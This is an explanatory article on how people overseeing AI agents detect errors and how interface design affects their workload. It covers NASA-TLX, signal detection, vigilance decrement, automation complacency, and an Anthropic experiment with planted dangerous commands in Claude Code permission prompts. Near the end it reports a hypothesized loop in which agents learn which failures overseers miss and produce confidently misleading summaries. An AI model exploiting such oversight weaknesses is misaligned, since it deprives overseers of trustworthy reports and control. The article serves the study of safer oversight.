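# How people overseeing AI agents detect errors, and how text, speech and gesture interfaces affect their workload

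## What an overseer does and how workload and error detection are measured

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and chooses its own actions, such as opening web pages or running commands. An overseer watches the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. In robotics and aviation, this person is usually called an operator. Psychologists and engineers studied the job in cockpits and power stations long before AI agents existed, and much of what they learned about attention also applies to overseeing agents. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems.

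Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervening, and they judge it by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The interface matters a good deal because most of what an overseer knows about an agent comes through a screen, a loudspeaker or another channel. How good an interface is depends on how many errors people catch with it and how hard they have to work.

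### The four steps of checking

Suppose a person asks an agent to compare the prices of a museum's annual and daily tickets, a task researchers have used to test how well people check an agent's written record. The agent finds the museum's website, reads two prices and reports that the annual ticket pays for itself after four visits.

The overseer first has to perceive what the agent did. Suppose the agent took the daily price from the student column. An overseer who sees only the final answer cannot detect this. The full trace (the displayed record of the agent's plan, actions and screenshots) contains evidence of the mistake, but it may be forty lines down, and the overseer may miss it. Attention also lapses for reasons that have little to do with the display. People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement), and they check less than they should when a system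 has usually been right (automation complacency).

The overseer then compares what the agent did with what the person wanted, which requires a standard. The request did not specify adult or student tickets, or whether special exhibitions count. If the overseer never settled those points, the agent uses its own interpretation, and a wrong interpretation looks just like a right answer. An overseer who does not know the prices must look them up, which takes much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

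An overseer who notices a mismatch still has to decide whether to treat it as an error. If the agent quoted an online price two euros below the price at the door, one overseer will call it an error and another will let it pass, though both noticed the difference. They differ in how much evidence they want before they object.

Finally, the overseer needs a working control in time to correct the error. If the agent has only written an answer, the overseer can ask again, but if it has already bought the annual ticket, it is too late to notice the student price. Overseers can also wrongly change work that was right. Gaube and colleagues point to research in which human oversight itself introduced inaccuracies and biases.

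*Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues from a 2025 research seminar, lists four conditions for effective oversight: epistemic access (being able to find out what matters), causal power (being able to change the outcome), self-control and fitting intentions. Overseers need epistemic access to perceive and compare, and causal power to correct. An interface can provide both, but it has much less influence on self-control and intentions, for instance when an employer pays overseers by the number of items they approve.

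### Supervisory control, and the two directions of an interface

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets the goal and the limits, a computer handles the moment-to-moment actions, and the person watches and intervenes when necessary. Examples include a pilot who enters an altitude into an autopilot and someone who hands an agent the ticket question. The person does much less of the labor than under manual control, but also has much less contact with the work. Someone working manually makes every movement and often notices a slip while making it.

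Human oversight varies in degree. A person "in the loop" approves the system's output before it takes effect, while a person "on the loop" monitors the process and can step in. For example, an overseer is in the loop when an agent asks permission before each command. If the agent instead runs while somebody watches, that person is on the loop, and the agent continues unless they intervene.

The output modality is the channel through which the machine reports to the person, such as text, a picture, speech, a warning tone or a vibration. The input modality is the channel through which the person commands the machine, such as typing, speaking, pointing or looking. Designers can choose the two separately, so a drone might send back video and take spoken commands. Researchers call an interface multimodal when it uses several modalities together, such as a spoken message with a map. Evidence about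 reports does not necessarily apply to commands, because hearing that the annual ticket costs 60 euros is a different task from telling the agent, aloud and unambiguously, which column of the price list to use.

### Workload and the NASA-TLX

People may catch the same errors with two interfaces but find one much more demanding to use. Hart and Staveland's 1988 paper, *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, defined workload as the cost a person incurs to reach a particular level of performance. On this definition, workload depends on the task, the circumstances and the person's skill, so the same trace can be easy to read for someone who knows the museum's website and hard for someone who does not.

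In *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), the psychologist Christopher Wickens compares the demand of a task with the person's capacity. While demand stays below capacity, the person has spare capacity to handle unexpected events, but performance breaks down once demand exceeds it. Spare capacity matters a great deal to an overseer, whose job is largely to wait for such events.

The standard measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed from 16 experiments ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. After finishing a task, the person rates it on six scales.

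| Scale | What the person rates |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task required |
| Physical demand | How much pushing, pulling, turning or other bodily activity it required |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace of the task created |
| Performance | How successful the person thinks they were (from good to poor, so a low number is good) |
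| Effort | How hard the person had to work, mentally and physically, to perform that well |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated and stressed, as against content and relaxed, the person felt |

Researchers usually turn each rating into a number up to 100 and combine the six in one of two ways. The raw score is their plain average. For the weighted score, the person also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks, in each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload of that task. The number of times a scale wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight:

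raw TLX = (sum of the six ratings) ÷ 6

weighted TLX = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

For example, an overseer might rate the ticket check at 70 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 40 for temporal demand, 30 for performance, 60 for effort and 30 for frustration. The raw score is 240 ÷ 6 = 40. With weights of 5, 0, 3, 2, 4 and 1 in the same order, the weighted score is 800 ÷ 15, or about 53. The weighted score is higher because the overseer gave the most weight to the scales they rated highest.

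Many researchers skip the weights. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) found 29 studies that compared weighted and raw scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others. The index has spread far beyond aviation, partly because the six ratings take less than a minute. *Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 10 percent of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, used it. The ratings are also fairly stable. When Hart and Staveland repeated one set after four weeks, the two sets correlated at 0.83.

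The NASA Task Load Index was less thoroughly developed and tested than its popularity suggests. The original validation study had six participants, all men, though each performed many trials on 13 tasks. The HRI Scale Database rates questionnaires for research on human-robot interaction, and its *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives the index 38 percent on a checklist of good practice in scale development.

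A more serious objection is that averaging makes sense only if the steps on a scale are equal, so that going from 20 to 30 means as much as going from 70 to 80. Statisticians call this an interval scale, as opposed to an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. Hart and Staveland conceded at the outset that their numbers "may not have provided even interval data." Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) tested this in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* and concluded that researchers can in most situations treat each scale as interval when analyzing groups, but only as ordinal for an individual. They also found that both ways of combining the six scales are mathematically meaningless, and they advise analyzing the scales one by one.

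*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* places constructs like workload toward the "operational" end of measurement, where the aim is to predict rather than to represent some quantity inside the person. By that standard, the total NASA-TLX score may be useful as a rough predictor. But it does not show whether an interface made people think harder or merely annoyed them, and the separate scales are better evidence for that.

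The performance scale poses a particular problem for measuring oversight because people rate their own success. An overseer who missed the student price has no reason to think the check went badly, so the miss lowers the total workload score. The scale's ends are also reversed, which *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026) found confuses people and leads to wrong responses.

Ratings also depend on what the person has just been doing, and people adjust how much of the scale they use to fit the tasks they are given. Hart doubted that anyone was close to defining a "redline," a score above which workload is too high in any setting. The difference between a score of 53 in one experiment and 40 in another therefore means very little, but the same difference between two interfaces in one experiment can be informative. Gesture studies need a further precaution because the wording of the physical demand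 scale suits whole-body effort, so *Just Like This* (2026) added a separate question about tired arms and hands.

### Secondary tasks and bodily signals

Performance on the main task is a poor substitute for a workload rating, because people can keep their error rate down by trying harder. Researchers who do not want to rely on ratings alone often add a secondary task. For example, while checking the agent's prices, the overseer might also press a key whenever a tone sounds. If the overseer responds more slowly with interface A than with interface B, interface A probably leaves less spare capacity. However, responding to the tone can add to the workload being measured. The method also shows little once a person has no spare capacity left.

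Physiological measures avoid the extra task. Researchers record heart activity, pupil size, eye movements or electrical activity in the brain, and can follow changes from moment to moment, whereas a questionnaire gives a single summary at the end. According to Kuo and colleagues, though, the field has not agreed on which signals are most reliable, and the equipment is specialized. Wickens adds that neither bodily signals nor ratings generally distinguish which mental resources a task uses. A designer therefore cannot tell from a wider pupil whether to move a message from the screen to a loudspeaker.

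Workload measures also do not always track performance, and sometimes they should not. Hart notes that watching for rare events looks undemanding to an observer, but people can rate its workload as extremely high because it is so boring. An interface that gives the overseer less to do therefore does not necessarily make the job easier.

### Telling errors from correct work

Detection rate, the share of actual errors that an overseer notices, is a misleading score on its own. Someone who rejects every answer the agent gives has a detection rate of 100 percent without having distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

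Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, deals with this problem. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory assumes that each item arouses some degree of suspicion in the overseer. Errors arouse more suspicion on average than correct work, but the two overlap, since a correct price can look odd and a wrong one ordinary. The overseer calls an item an error when suspicion passes a threshold, known as the criterion. Two rates describe the results: the hit rate, which is another name for the detection rate, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct items that the overseer rejects.

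From these, researchers calculate sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), and the placement of the criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, and z is positive for proportions above one half and negative for those below. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell errors from correct work. A negative c means the person readily calls things errors, and a positive c means they are reluctant to.

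In a hypothetical example, two overseers, Anna and Ben, each check 100 price comparisons, 20 of which contain an error. Both catch 16 of the errors, but Anna wrongly rejects 8 of the 80 correct comparisons, while Ben wrongly rejects 48.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 | −½ (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22 |
| Ben | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 | −½ (0.84 + 0.25) = −0.55 |

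Anna and Ben have the same detection rate, but Anna is far better at telling good answers from bad. Ben reaches 80 percent by objecting to most of the answers he sees. Overall accuracy is not enough to judge an overseer either, since one who approved all 100 answers without reading them would be right 80 times.

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their criterion for calling an item faulty has changed, and remedies for that would not work if the inspectors had instead become less sensitive, meaning worse at telling faulty items from sound ones. The paper also describes radiologists in the 1940s who classified the same X-rays differently, partly because their criteria differed. The remedy was to read every image once with a low criterion, then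 reread the suspicious ones with a high one. For an agent's interface, the same reasoning suggests that a banner urging people to "check carefully" may only move the criterion, so that people catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Showing the price page beside the agent's answer has a better chance of raising sensitivity.

d′ is independent of the criterion only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for errors and for correct work. Researchers can't test this with simple yes-or-no judgments. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, they often add half a case to each count before calculating. If every item in an experiment contains an error, there is no false alarm rate, so researchers can't tell whether a high detection rate reflects skill or general distrust. Correction, the last step of the overseer's work, needs a separate measure from d′ and c because someone can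 flag the right error and then repair it badly.

### Which tasks get in each other's way

Overseers often do two things at once, such as following a robot on a map while reading its messages. Wickens's multiple resource theory is an account of when such pairs of tasks interfere. People do not have one general pool of attention, on this view, but several partly separate ones, which differ along four dimensions:

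- Stages: perceiving and thinking draw on different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Codes: spatial work, such as judging positions or steering by hand, draws on different resources from verbal work, such as reading, listening to words or speaking.
- Modalities: seeing draws on different resources from hearing.
- Visual channels: focal vision, for reading and recognizing things, differs from ambient vision, which handles orientation and movement across the whole visual field.

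Two tasks interfere more when they need the same resources. Two visual tasks compete, and so do two verbal tasks or two tasks for the hands. Wickens gives a simple way to score this. Each task gets 0 points for demand if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult, and the pair gets a further point for each of the four dimensions on which the tasks overlap. The total runs from 0 to 8. Applied to an overseer with two easy tasks, the scheme gives these results:

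| What the overseer is doing | How the report arrives | Overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a map | Speech | Stage | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Reading a log | Speech | Stage, code | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Watching a map | Text | Stage, modality, visual channel | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Reading a log | Text | Stage, code, modality, visual channel | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Speech should therefore help most when the overseer is watching something spatial, and less when they are reading. Similarly, a spoken command should interfere little with steering by hand, whereas a gesture also needs the hands. If the overseer is reading or talking, gesture may be the better choice, because a spoken command adds to their verbal work and pointing does not.

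The theory has done well in some tests. In a driving simulator, people drove on roads of three levels of difficulty while doing a second task, which was presented by sound, on a display at eye level or on a lower display. The model accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how drivers responded to hazards and 92 percent of the variation in how they performed the second task. Those figures are based on only nine combinations of road difficulty and presentation method, so the close fit is less impressive than it sounds. The model predicted lane keeping poorly. Drivers protected that task at the expense of the others, and they could do some of it with ambient vision, which that version of the model left out.

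Wickens acknowledges several limits of the theory. It can rank interfaces but cannot show whether any of them is good enough. Its total score does not indicate which of two competing tasks will suffer. Its four dimensions leave out touch, which limits its use for designing vibrating alerts. Sound can also draw attention at the wrong moment (auditory preemption), so a spoken report might distract an overseer from the screen where the error is visible. The theory matters mainly when several tasks together overload a person. As far as resources go, an overseer with one easy task and plenty of time may do equally well with speech or text, and other differences then matter more, such as being able to reread a line.

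### What makes an overseer's task complex

Task complexity here means how many steps, items, conditions or simultaneous duties the overseer must keep track of. Experimenters raise it in several quite different ways. They can add items, so that the overseer checks ticket prices at six museums instead of one, or watches six robots. The number of robots or agents one person can manage is called fan-out. They can add steps, so that the overseer has to remember the third page the agent opened because an error there affects everything after it. Or they can add a second task, such as answering radio messages while monitoring.

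Some experiments keep all of these constant and make the work harder to see. In *Impact of Cognitive Load on Human Trust in Hybrid Human-Robot Collaboration* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 54 people each built a pyramid of ten blocks together with a robot arm. Participants watched the blocks directly, through cameras, or through cameras with the picture inverted. NASA-TLX ratings were higher with the inverted picture than with the direct view (p = 0.041), although the number of blocks never changed. Educational psychologists would call the added burden extraneous load, which comes from how a task is presented, while intrinsic load comes from the task itself. A better interface can remove extraneous load. It cannot reduce the number of museums an overseer is responsible for, but it can help the overseer keep track of all six.

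Multiple resource theory suggests that the choice between speech, text and gesture will matter most when the complexity comes from a second task, because only a second task competes with the first for the overseer's eyes, ears or hands. The theory gives much less guidance when the complexity comes from a longer trace or a longer list of museums. In those cases, the overseer is more likely to have trouble finding the one wrong price among many right ones and remembering what it affects.

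## Watching automation that rarely fails

Research on how well people watch for rare events began with British radar crews in the Second World War. The crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips made by German submarines, and they missed more blips the longer they watched. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a National Research Council book on workload, describes the crews as highly trained and clearly motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

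Mackworth studied monitoring with a very simple task. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the participant had to report it. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experiments with many other tasks found the same decline, called the vigilance decrement. In most of them, the decline ended after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss occurred in the first 15.

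Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline in performance. A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another version, participants kept watch while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made their performance worse overall, but they improved sharply when the call came and told them to try harder. Telling people that an aircraft was entering a danger zone and that they should expect more signals had no effect. Feedback on their performance helped, but an overseer who misses an agent's error often gets none.

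Psychologists disagree about whether detection falls because sensitivity drops or because the criterion rises. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, traces the disagreement to 1963, when Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a higher criterion and Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. That same year, Jerison and Pickett suggested that people stop attending to the display for stretches of time. People who are daydreaming report neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a higher criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Many researchers came to think that sensitivity falls mainly when events come quickly, but according to the review this is now in doubt, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of the experiments. The cause matters in practice because making the display clearer won't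 help if people have stopped looking at it.

People listening for signals generally detect more of them, and perform more steadily, than people watching a screen, partly because people can look away from a screen. When experimenters fix the display so that participants cannot avoid seeing it, they perform about as well as listeners. Presenting the same signal in both sound and vision works better than using either alone.

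### The 1993 flight-simulator experiment

Pilots have to monitor automation while doing other tasks, whereas Mackworth's participants mostly had nothing else to do. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested what happens to monitoring when people are busy. Participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simplified cockpit tasks that NASA had developed for personal computers. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level. Meanwhile, automation monitored four gauges showing the temperature and pressure of two engines. It usually corrected any pointer that moved out of its normal range. When it failed to, the participant was supposed to notice and press a key.

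Forty people took part across two experiments, each completing four 30-minute sessions. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation corrected 87.5 percent of malfunctions for some participants and 56.25 percent for others. In the variable-reliability condition, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Each ten-minute period had 16 malfunctions, so the automation left participants two to correct at the higher level and seven at the lower.

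Participants detected 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability varied and 33 percent when it was constant, a gap that appeared after about 20 minutes. The number of failures can't explain the difference by itself, because the variable automation's average reliability lay between the two constant levels. Parasuraman and his colleagues called the poor monitoring complacency. It probably wasn't a flaw of character, because participants caught most malfunctions when they monitored the engines without automation, even with the same two manual tasks to do.

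In the second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected nearly all the failures, whether the reliability was constant or variable. The gauges were just as easy to read in both experiments. Monitoring was hard in the first experiment because participants also had two other tasks, and all three required vision. Wickens's multiple resource theory predicts that tasks that overlap in this way will interfere with each other.

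Other kinds of complexity have less consistent effects. Jerison found that when people watched three displays at once, detection declined from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed a fair number of signals throughout. The National Research Council chapter calls the problem "perplexing." A more demanding display may hold a person's attention as well as strain it, which could explain the mixed results. A joystick task elsewhere on the screen takes attention away from the gauges without helping to hold it there.

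### Single failures and other replications

Even the most reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed twice every ten minutes, a rate no airline would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), therefore let the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. One group did all three cockpit tasks, a second only watched the engines, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task. People doing all three tasks were worse at noticing the single automation failure than at noticing a malfunction when they monitored the engines without automation.

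People with all three tasks and people doing the simple vigilance task were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only watched the engines noticed it equally well early and late. So a moderately complex display kept people attentive for half an hour when it was their only job, but a very simple display did not. Each person had only one failure to detect, so this is a much coarser measurement than the 1993 detection rates.

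Putting information in front of people evidently does not ensure that they check it. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the center to test whether their position explained the missed failures. The study had only 12 participants, but the result was the same as before. Monitoring was poor when the automation's reliability was constant and good when it varied.

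Bailey and Scerbo (2007) ran two further studies in which people flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays for failures. Participants trusted the system more when it was more reliable, and the more they trusted it, the less well they monitored it. Monitoring suffered most on the demanding displays. This suggests that better automation may not make oversight easier, because people check less just as the remaining errors become harder to anticipate.

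In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also covered automation bias, in which people rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information themselves. This leads to omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid when it is wrong.

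In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants fly a simulated flight with gauges that were always correct, and gave some of them an aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, people with the aid missed the event 41 percent of the time, while people without it missed 3 percent. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65 percent of the time. The participants could see the gauges and knew they were more trustworthy than the aid. An overseer reading an AI agent's confident report beside the page it came from is in much the same position.

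### Why people stop noticing

One explanation for the decline is under-arousal, meaning that dull work makes people drowsy and less alert. This fits the clock test, where the telephone call woke people up and Mackworth found that amphetamines kept performance from falling. But it does not explain the 1993 experiment well, because the people with the dullest job, who only watched gauges, caught nearly everything, while people with three tasks caught much less.

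A second theory is that watching uses up a limited supply of attention. Rest restores performance, as the theory predicts, and detection falls further when events that each need checking come faster. People also rate vigilance tasks as hard work on the NASA-TLX. But the effect of the telephone call is again hard to explain, because someone who has run out of attention should not get it back on hearing a voice. And in 1993 the variable-reliability participants did the same three tasks for the same length of time and still detected 82 percent of the failures. A shortage of attention may be necessary for complacency in such settings, but it is not enough to cause it.

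Perhaps people learn that failures are rare and stop expecting them. The best evidence comes from experiments that varied how often signals appeared during training. People trained with frequent signals later detected more than people trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. This also explains why a single failure is easier to notice before a long run of flawless performance than after it. It explains less well the results of the constant-reliability participants, who had good reason to expect more failures because their automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes. They may instead have learned that the automation was stable and that they already knew how far to trust it.

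The remaining account is that people may be dividing their attention sensibly. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor has to look away sometimes. Suppose a malfunction is visible for ten seconds and the best way to share attention among three tasks allows a glance at the gauges every 20 seconds. The ideal monitor will then miss half the malfunctions. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often people should look and then show that they look less often. The 1993 experiment had no such benchmark. On this view, people with only the gauges to watch did so well because looking at them took no time away from other tasks.

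A 2004 experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson gives some support to the accounts based on expectation and sensible allocation. They used the same kind of cockpit tasks but told participants how the automation's reliability depended on circumstances. Participants then detected more failures without doing worse on their other tasks. They were just as busy as before, so a fixed shortage of attention cannot explain the improvement. However, the 1997 experiment by Singh and his colleagues counts against deliberate allocation. They found no sign of a trade-off between the tasks, which should have appeared if people had moved attention from the gauges to where it was more useful.

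The most plausible explanation combines these accounts. Competing tasks force people to choose where to look, and they choose based on what they have learned about the automation, sometimes poorly. Boredom probably matters more when there is nothing else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey similarly treated attention as central to both complacency and automation bias.

If learned expectations are part of the problem, occasional practice at the task should help. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, handed the engine task back to participants for ten minutes partway through the work. When the automation took over again, these participants detected more of its failures than people who had never had the task back. Detection improved whether the experimenters scheduled the handover in advance or made it depend on how well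 the person was monitoring. The experiment does not establish why, since the active work could have refreshed people's attention, changed their expectations, or both.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, apply the same findings to AI in a submarine's cyber defense. Their proposed system would handle more alerts on its own when the crew is busy, which they acknowledge could teach the crew to approve whatever it does. They would therefore also send the crew cases to review at intervals, partly to keep the automation's reliability from seeming constant. They have no data yet on whether this works.

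### How much to automate

The cockpit experiments mostly compared automation with manual work, or one pattern of reliability with another. A designer also has to decide how much of a task to automate. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments on this question in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). Their measure, the degree of automation, rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more of the work within a stage. The stages, in order, are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

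As the degree of automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, though less consistently. When the automation failed, people who had been using a higher degree of it performed worse. They also had poorer situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what was likely to happen next. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analyzing information and began to select actions. AI agents are well past that point because they are built to select actions.

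Low workload is part of what makes automation that rarely fails hard to oversee. An interface that lets an agent do more will probably get better workload ratings on the NASA-TLX while all goes well, but those ratings don't show when the overseer is losing track of the work.

Jamieson and Skraaning's *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) challenges how widely the result applies. Most of the experiments behind it used simple laboratory tasks, often with students who had trained for an hour or two. Jamieson and Skraaning studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-offs. Professional crews have years of experience with the process, written procedures and colleagues to consult, any of which might protect them when automation fails.

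Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that the simulator study was not a proper test. They thought the type of automation was a poor choice and noted that the study did not measure routine performance, which is half of the supposed trade-off. They also criticized how it assessed situation awareness, suspected it had too little data to detect an effect, and noted that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.

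The reply gives good reasons not to treat the simulator result as a refutation. But it does not provide evidence that the effect holds for experts in realistic work, and a meta-analysis of laboratory tasks cannot provide it either. For AI agents, the laboratory evidence may be the closer match in one respect, since many people who oversee agents have little training in doing so and no crew around them. It is a poor match in another respect, because a cockpit gauge has a marked normal range and much of an agent's work has no equivalent.

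### Bainbridge's ironies and the overseers of AI agents

All of these experiments lasted hours or at most days, but Lisanne Bainbridge was concerned with what automation does to people over years. Her essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants and aircraft, and contains no experiment. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the rest, including the hardest part, which is taking over when something has gone wrong. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Operators who learned the job by hand may manage, but their successors will not have had that chance.

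Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. She asked how a person is supposed to check a computer's decisions as they happen if the company uses the computer because it decides better or faster than a person. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

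In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend her argument to AI agents, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer." An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve actions, judge the agent's choices and foresee their consequences, while the agent produces plans and messages faster than anyone can read them. Users grow tired of approving things and stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues argue that, over the longer term, people who leave the work to agents lose the knowledge and critical judgment needed to catch the agents' mistakes.

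Mitchell and colleagues make this case in a position paper, citing evidence that varies a good deal in how directly it bears on the claim. The strongest evidence comes from decades of experiments in which people consistently monitored reliable automation poorly over minutes and hours when they had other things to do. In interviews and self-reports, some developers also say they feel distant from the code their agents write.

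Most of the evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes from people who used AI as an assistant. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterward. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither study involved anyone overseeing an agent. To show that oversight itself erodes skill, researchers would have to test people's ability to catch errors before and after months of overseeing agents, and compare them with similar people who did the work themselves.

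Mitchell and colleagues describe what they call a "potential" feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favor agents that produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would tire and mislead overseers further. An agent might also learn which failures people tend not to notice. Each link is plausible, and other research has found that users prefer AI models that flatter them, but nobody has yet demonstrated the whole loop.

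They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize as a plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point is convincing, but the second is more speculative, because more capable agents may also make fewer of the mistakes that people need to catch. Complacency research suggests that fewer mistakes would leave overseers less prepared for those that remain, but it doesn't show whether total harm would rise or fall.

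Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations also take attention to read and can be wrong. They would add breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Mackworth's results with rest periods support the breaks. The 1996 handover experiment gives some support to practice, though only over a single session rather than a career.

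They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, much as airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. Vigilance research also supports trying this, since people who see frequent signals in training detect more of them later. Planted errors would help only if they resembled the agent's real ones, and overseers would have to spend time on errors the agent didn't make. But they would let an employer track the detection rate over months, a measurement now missing from the argument about degraded overseers.

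## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, ran a large experiment with planted errors. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a person's computer. In manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, and shows a permission prompt, a short text message asking the person to approve or refuse the action. Someone who answers every prompt is in the loop for each command.

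The experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that new sessions on several plans would default to auto mode instead of having the person approve commands one at a time. In auto mode, a second AI model (the classifier) reviews risky actions instead of the person, blocking those it judges dangerous and letting the rest run.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

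Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study, in which they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

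Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent, compared with 15 percent of the commands that it blocked. Having both check every command would have raised the share caught from the classifier's 89 percent to just under 90.

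Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline resembles the vigilance decrement, although Anthropic measured time on task in prompts rather than minutes. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

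### Why people approve prompts but reject plans

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported a figure of 93 percent and described approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

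If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect overseer will approve 97 percent of them, so a 97 percent approval rate does not prove carelessness. The rate is suspicious because most people in the experiment also approved a command they should have refused.

When Claude Code shows the same users a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39 percent of the time, much more often than they reject individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, but the gap could have other explanations.

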